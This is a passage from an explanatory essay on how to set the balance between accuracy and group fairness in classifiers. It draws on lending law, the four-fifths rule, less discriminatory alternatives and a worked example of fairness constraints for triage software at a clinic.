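Another option is to let people negotiate. Luo and colleagues formed three teams of six (one person missed the session) and asked each to agree unanimously on a measure. The first team narrowed the list by majority vote until it split three to three. In the second, each member justified their top three measures, but nobody changed their mind. A vote then failed because the team accepted only unanimous results. In the third, a few people dominated the debate. All three teams eventually compromised by combining conditional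 statistical parity with one or two measures of individual fairness. Two teams put conditional statistical parity first, and the other put counterfactual fairness first.

The teams ranked the measures, but a designer would still need to know how much accuracy to give up for each and what to do when the measures conflict. The teams may have reached agreement partly because they did not have to decide this.

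Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, quantify a compromise between two parties. They train a model with a weight on each of several fairness measures, and shift the weight between the two parties' preferred measures. On the COMPAS data, they assume that public safety advocates want similar treatment for reoffenders with similar records, and that civil rights organisations want equal outcomes across groups. Each party's measure is a ratio, where 1 means equality.

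| Weights (public safety, civil rights) | Public safety measure | Civil rights measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.6% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.7% |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.3% |

Weighting the two sides equally does not benefit them equally. The public safety side gets a quarter of what it could gain between the two extremes, while the civil rights side gets 60%. In a second example, on healthcare, equal weights favour the party that wants similar individuals treated similarly. The accuracy figures for COMPAS are suspiciously high, since Chai and colleagues' models reached only about 66% on it. The model behind these figures may have had access to information that reveals the outcome.

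Rahman and colleagues call these settings consensus solutions, but they inferred each party's preferences from the literature and consulted nobody. Their framework shows what each compromise would involve, but they offer no rule for choosing among the settings, so the parties would have to agree on one themselves.

### Who should be asked?

Developers set most weights today because they build the models. They understand the measures, but they have no special authority to decide how to weigh a patient's safety against equal treatment, and their views may be unusual. Luo and colleagues found that lay people preferred different measures from those AI experts commonly use, and they cite a study in which loan officers and data scientists also disagreed.

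Bosri and colleagues argue for consulting the people affected by the decisions, since they are the largest group with a stake and they bear the consequences. But these people have interests of their own. Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney give the example of bail, where a defendant mainly wants not to be jailed wrongly, a judge wants not to release someone who will reoffend, and the wider public may worry about bias against disadvantaged groups. Tong and colleagues also cite evidence that people rate an algorithm as fairer when it decides in their favour. In triage, almost anyone could become a patient, but a group making up 5% of patients would have little influence in a representative sample.

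Officials, such as hospital board members or regulators, can be held responsible for the decision and can weigh the interests of people who did not take part in it. They may also give too much weight to their institution's costs. It would be reasonable for patients from every group, including small ones, to say how bad each kind of mistake and each gap between groups would be, and for an accountable body to choose the final weights and publish its reasons. Reporting each patient group's weights separately would show whether the final choice overrules any group.

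The existing studies are a poor substitute for such a consultation because none of their samples resembles the patients in an emergency department. Almost 95% of Yokota and Nakao's participants had built a machine learning model, and all of Kandul and colleagues' participants had a background in science or engineering. Tong and colleagues recruited through a university computing department, graduate dormitories and data science groups.

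Whoever writes the questions also has influence, because they choose the groups, the measures and the options. If they ask only for a weight, they assume that the classifier should be used. In three of Bosri and colleagues' four scenarios, participants significantly preferred a human decision to an automated one, and people cannot express that preference by choosing a value of λ.

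## How else can a balance be set for a deployment?

A designer can set a balance without asking anyone for a weight. They can fix a fairness limit and maximise accuracy, or fix an accuracy budget (the most accuracy the deployer will give up) and minimise the fairness violation. They can also plot the frontier between accuracy and fairness and let people pick a point on it, or take the point where the curve bends most sharply.

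### Limits, budgets and bends

A limit and a budget both select points on the same frontier. A limit caps the gap between groups and leaves the loss of accuracy open, while a budget does the reverse. For example, the three-group clinic could use demographic parity and set either a limit of 0.15 on the largest gap or a budget of five percentage points of lost accuracy.

| Rule | Attribute-aware classifier | Attribute-blind classifier |
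|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.15 | Gap 0.15, error 5% | Gap 0.15, error 16.7% |
| Budget of 5 points | Gap 0.15, error 5% | Gap 0.255, error 5% |

The two rules agree for the aware classifier. For the blind classifier, the limit more than triples the error, while the budget leaves most of the original 0.30 gap.

Taufiq and colleagues argue against setting the same limit on parity violations for every dataset, because it reduces accuracy only a little where the groups have similar true rates but a lot where they differ. They prefer to work out the smallest violation possible at each level of accuracy. A budget for lost accuracy, by contrast, allows the largest gaps where gaps are hardest to close, and the people disadvantaged by them may not accept that difficulty as a justification.

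US lenders already work with accuracy budgets. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. When tests show that a model disadvantages a group, staff look for a fairer model that performs about as well. A few firms trained thousands of candidates and picked the fairest of those within 1–2% of the original's performance. Most firms decided case by case how much loss to accept, and business managers had the final say. Some modellers refused to accept any loss. One interviewee thought this inconsistent, because firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it.

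*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists common tolerances. An alternative may count as good enough if it is within one or two percentage points of the original, falls inside the original's confidence interval, or beats an earlier version of the lender's system. The confidence interval is a poor standard because a smaller test sample makes it wider and so easier to meet. For a model that is 80% accurate, the interval extends 3.5 points either side with 500 test cases but only 0.35 points with 50,000. Beating an earlier system is a weak standard if that system was bad.

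Choosing the bend in the curve doesn't require anyone to name a number, but the bend's position can depend on how the axes are scaled. Suppose the error added by a fairness limit is 0.0025 divided by the gap, so that a gap of 0.05 adds five percentage points of error. With equal scales on both axes, the curve bends most sharply at that point. If the designer stretches the gap axis to four times its length, the sharpest bend moves to a gap of 0.025, which adds ten points. The clinic's own frontier has a true corner at a gap of 0.10, and stretching the axes doesn't move it. That corner marks where further reductions in the gap start to add error faster, but the clinic still has to decide whether those reductions are worth the added error.

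### Choosing after seeing the options

In *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) argue for plotting the options first. They point out that setting a limit assumes the designer already knows which fairness measure matters and what values are achievable. They accept that a limit takes less computation when both are clear.

ManyFairHPO searches over the settings of ordinary models, such as the depth of a decision tree. It scores each model on predictive performance (the F1 score) and on four fairness measures: demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds, and an individual measure that penalises different treatment of people with the same recorded outcome. The search keeps every model that no other model beats on all five scores. People set weights and select a model only after examining where the measures conflict.

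The case study uses data on nearly 30,000 law school applicants and two imaginary parties, a university and its diversity committee. They begin with equal weights on performance and parity, then compare two models with similar error. The model chosen for parity accepts 13% of Black applicants, 18 points below the rate for white applicants. The model chosen for individual fairness accepts 8%, which is 23 points below. The parties worry that some students admitted by the parity model would struggle, which could reinforce prejudice against Black students. They change the weights to 0.5 for performance, 0.2 for parity and 0.3 for individual fairness.

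That worry deserves more scrutiny than it gets in the case study. By Robertson and colleagues' figures, three of the five extra percentage points were qualified applicants whom the individually fair model rejected. Real participants might have objected to losing them. The study also had only two classes and two groups, like the other experiments.

Optimising all five scores together gave frontiers about as good as those from optimising performance against one fairness measure at a time. For parity, ManyFairHPO beat the reductions approach in nine of 12 combinations of dataset and model type. However, Robertson and colleagues applied reductions only to the most accurate settings, whereas ManyFairHPO could choose among many.

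People who first see how much accuracy they would lose by narrowing the gap between groups may also persuade themselves to accept a gap they would have called unacceptable beforehand. A simple precaution is to write down provisional limits on the gap and the accuracy loss before anyone plots the trade-off curve, and to explain any later change.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known legal limit is the four-fifths rule, from US employment guidelines adopted in 1978. Under this rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. A lower ratio counts as evidence of discrimination, not proof. In the loan example of Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney, the rule excluded about half of 10,000 randomly chosen pairs of thresholds. They noted in 2020 that the law had set no similar baseline for differences in error rates.

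The rule assumes that there is one outcome people want, such as a job. A clinic with three labels would have to decide which label counts as being selected. If the rule covers only "high need", the clinic's perfect classifier fails, because group A's share of that label is 40% of group C's. An attribute-aware classifier can satisfy the rule with an error rate of 7.5%. If the rule covers all three labels, the lowest possible error rate is 8.2%, and each group receives one label 38.5% of the time and the other two 30.8% each. The best classifier for a limit of 0.10 on differences fails in both cases, because the groups' shares of each label range from 30% to 40%, a ratio of 0.75.

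### Less discriminatory alternatives

The four-fifths rule belongs to the law on disparate impact, which covers neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a group. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes how a case proceeds. The plaintiff shows a disparity, the firm replies that its practice serves a legitimate business need, and the plaintiff can then point to an alternative that would serve that need equally well with less disparity.

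This amounts to a limit on how much accuracy may be lost, often set at zero. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) minimise a disparity, such as the largest gap between groups in the rate of missed positives, while keeping the rates of missed positives and false alarms under fixed ceilings. In a summary of the work, Gillis and colleagues list as an open question whether an alternative must match the original's accuracy or may lose some.

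Laufer and colleagues require an alternative to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. They add that the accuracy and the gap must both be reasonable projections of future performance, because anyone can construct a rule that looks perfect on existing data. For example, a useless rule could select exactly the people who succeeded in the firm's old records and then everyone who applied later. It would have perfect accuracy on the old records and no disparity among the later applicants.

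They also work out when a firm can truthfully claim that no alternative exists. Let utility be the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. With two groups, of which the first has the higher true rate, a classifier with no disparity and equal or better utility exists as long as the original's utility is at most

$$U^* = 1 - \min\left(\frac{n_1}{n_+},\ \frac{n_2}{n_-}\right)(\pi_1 - \pi_2)$$

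Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of people whose true labels are positive and negative, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the shares of each group whose true label is positive. Suppose each group has 500 loan applicants, and 50% of the first group and 30% of the second would repay. A bank could accept everyone who would repay plus 100 people from the second group who would not. Both groups would then have an acceptance rate of 50%, and the utility would be 0.83. A real model that accepts 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not has a utility of 0.60.

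The result weakens the claim that a gap is mathematically inevitable, but it doesn't give the bank a better model. The calculation assumes that the bank knows who will repay. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that such alternatives may be unavailable or hard to find.

A simple search can still help. Laufer and colleagues retrained a model on up to 100 random resamples of US census data and kept the version with the smallest gap on separate data. The more versions they tried, the smaller the gap became on a final test set, with no loss of utility. Most of the firms that Black and colleagues studied used a cruder method, removing one input at a time and retraining. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different families of models as well as versions of one, using mortgage lending as its example.

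A regulator with limited data can use a statistical test to look for an alternative. Liu and colleagues test the hypothesis that no other algorithm is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, with an improvement in one of these. If the sample is small, failing to find an alternative is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Where the law stands

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that firms themselves should have to make a reasonable search for fairer alternatives, because nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has one. US federal policy has since moved the other way. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the consumer law centre NCLC. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that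 removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule takes effect on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

The rule changes the regulation but not the Act. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that the Act itself covers disparate impact. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's new reading. States such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. Separate federal laws also cover employment and housing.

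A lender that stops searching for alternatives therefore still runs a legal risk. But the people Black and colleagues interviewed said routine examinations by regulators drove their work far more than lawsuits did. If examiners stop asking about disparate impact, many lenders may stop looking for it. Even before the change, regulators had not told lenders which measure to use or how much performance to give up.

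The European Union's AI Act (2024) lists emergency triage software as high-risk, so its developers must look for biases in their data and take steps against them. The Act lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose under strict conditions, but it sets no maximum gap between groups. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so a hospital has to check which date applies to its system.

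Whether a classifier may use a person's group when it predicts is a separate question. US lending law also forbids disparate treatment, which means deciding on the basis of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Setting a separate threshold for each racial group would be open disparate treatment. Many lenders go further and keep group data away from the people who build the models. A second team tests the models, often using race estimated from surnames and addresses. One lender lets its modellers run an automatic bias check but limits the number of runs so they can't work out the group data by trial and error.

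Many lenders also believe that using group data in training is too risky, although some academics disagree. If the lenders are right, they can't use most of the methods in this field, including those that produce attribute-blind classifiers. The rules differ between sectors. In medicine, for example, age and sex are ordinary inputs. A deployer should settle how it may use group data before plotting a frontier, because that determines which frontier applies.

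### Models that can be adjusted after training

Laws and policies can change after a model is in use, and retraining a large model for each new limit takes a lot of computation. Post-processing avoids retraining, and several newer methods are designed to combine its flexibility with the better trade-offs that in-processing sometimes achieves.

The single network that Taufiq and colleagues use to trace the frontier takes the trade-off weight as an input, so the balance can be changed without retraining. However, such a network may have to be about twice as wide as separately trained ones to match them.

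Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, instead train two sets of network parameters together, one for accuracy and one that also penalises unfairness. The designer then sets the balance by blending them, for example with 70% of the first and 30% of the second. Training also covers random blends, so that intermediate settings work well. On average, training took 36% longer than for one ordinary model, and the method doubled the memory needed. On one census task, training took 4.25 seconds, compared with 3.53 for a model with a single fixed balance, so training 100 fixed models would take about six minutes. The results were usually as good as those of the fixed models. The classifier doesn't need to know a person's group.

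In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi let the designer set a fairness limit directly. Like ordinary post-processing, their method adjusts a threshold for each group, but it first trains the network differently. If exact parity would change a person's decision, training moves that person's score towards the threshold that gives exact parity. Loosening the limit slightly then restores more of the original decisions, and more accuracy, than it would without this training. On celebrity photos, applying a new limit took about 0.05 seconds, whereas retraining two competing methods took 37 and 76 minutes. Ordinary post-processing was just as quick to adjust, so the extra training improves the trade-off rather than the speed. The method uses each person's group at prediction time, which could rule it out in lending.

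The experiments for all three methods used two classes. Sakata and Fukuchi warn that extending their method to more classes or to intersectional groups would take substantial work, because simple thresholds would no longer suffice. For a clinic with three labels, the post-processing versions of LinearPost and OptFair are more practical for keeping the balance adjustable.

Easy adjustment also carries a risk. Han, Chen and colleagues suggest that the balance could vary with the stakes for different individuals. But if a hospital used different settings for different patients, it would create a new inequality that no test of a single setting could detect. Changing the setting should need the same approval as the original choice.

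### One deployment from start to finish

Suppose the three-group clinic wants to deploy triage software that, as in an earlier example, recognises 90% of high-need patients in group A, 80% in B and 60% in C. The clinic has group data for training and testing, but has decided that the software will not receive a patient's group as an input. It sets aside the records of 12,000 past patients for validation and another 12,000 for a final test, with 4,000 from each group in each set.

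The clinic first chooses equal opportunity as its fairness criterion, measured by the largest gap between groups, across all classes, in the share of a class's patients that the software labels correctly. It rejects demographic parity because the groups' needs really differ, so assigning each label to the same share of every group would require deliberate mistakes. The chosen measure ignores which wrong label a patient receives, so the clinic will also check how many high-need patients in each group are labelled "low need".

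Before plotting anything, a committee that includes patients from every group writes down its requirements. The largest gap must be no more than 0.15, half of what it is now. Accuracy may fall by at most three percentage points, and the software may label at most 38% of patients "high need", because the clinic has urgent places for only that many. The share of high-need patients the software recognizes may not fall by more than five points in any group, which prevents the software from closing the gap mainly by doing worse for group A.

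The designer then adjusts the software to five settings and measures each on the validation data. In every setting, the largest gap is between A and C in recognising high need.

| Setting | High need recognised (A, B, C) | Largest gap | Accuracy | Labelled high need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unadjusted) | 90%, 80%, 60% | 0.30 | 78.0% | 28% |
| 2 | 89%, 80%, 69% | 0.20 | 77.8% | 31% |
| 3 | 88%, 81%, 74% | 0.14 | 77.2% | 33% |
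| 4 | 88%, 82%, 79% | 0.09 | 76.2% | 36% |
| 5 | 88%, 84%, 84% | 0.04 | 73.8% | 41% |

The measured results for settings 3 and 4 meet all the requirements. The committee would choose setting 3, the more accurate, if it used only a limit, and setting 4, the fairer, if it used only a budget. But the margin of error for the gap is about 0.04 once the designer allows for nine comparisons. The true gap at setting 3 could therefore be as large as 0.18, so the committee chooses setting 4.

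The designer now runs setting 4 once on the untouched data. It recognises 87% of high-need patients in A and 77% in C, a gap of 0.10. With the margin of error, the gap is at most 0.14, which is within the limit. Accuracy is 76.1%, compared with 77.9% for the unadjusted software on the same patients, a loss of 1.8 points. If exactly one of the two versions is correct for 12% of patients, the margin of error for this loss is 0.6 points, so the loss is at most 2.4 points. The other gaps are small, and few high-need patients in any group are labelled "low need".

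If the software had failed this test, the clinic would have needed new test data before trying another setting, because it had already used these patients' data. If no setting had met every requirement, the committee would have had to relax one openly, look for better information about C's patients, or keep the nurses' current system.

The clinic records its criterion, why it rejected parity, the requirements and who set them, the full table, each group's results and any dissent. A later committee can then see which facts the choice depended on. The record also helps with regulators. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that the lawyer's firm documents its searches for this reason.

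Finally, the clinic decides which changes would make it revisit the choice. A change in the patient population can make the software label more patients "high need" than the clinic has places for, even if the fairness gap stays the same. Suppose group C grows from a third to half of all patients while A and B shrink equally. If the software's error rates within each group and class stay the same, so does the gap. But the share of patients with high need rises from 33% to 37.5%, and the software would label about 39% "high need", which exceeds the clinic's capacity.

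Each day, the clinic can monitor the mix of patients and the labels they receive. Recognition rates are harder to monitor because true need becomes clear only later, if at all. Laufer and colleagues describe the same problem in lending, where repayment can take years to observe. The software can also influence the records used to judge it. If doctors admit patients to intensive care partly because of the software's label, those admissions will make the label look correct. Baumann classifies such feedback loops and explains how they can amplify bias over time. The clinic could reduce the problem by having doctors review a random sample of cases without seeing the label.

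With 40 high-need patients from A and 100 from C each month, the monthly gap would have a margin of error of about 0.13, so the clinic should not react to one bad month. Over a year the margin falls to about 0.04. The committee agrees to review the setting every year, and sooner if any group's share of patients changes by more than five percentage points, if the clinic adds a new test or a new group, or if the law changes. Each review starts with new validation data, and any new setting must pass a test on patients whose data the designer has not used before.
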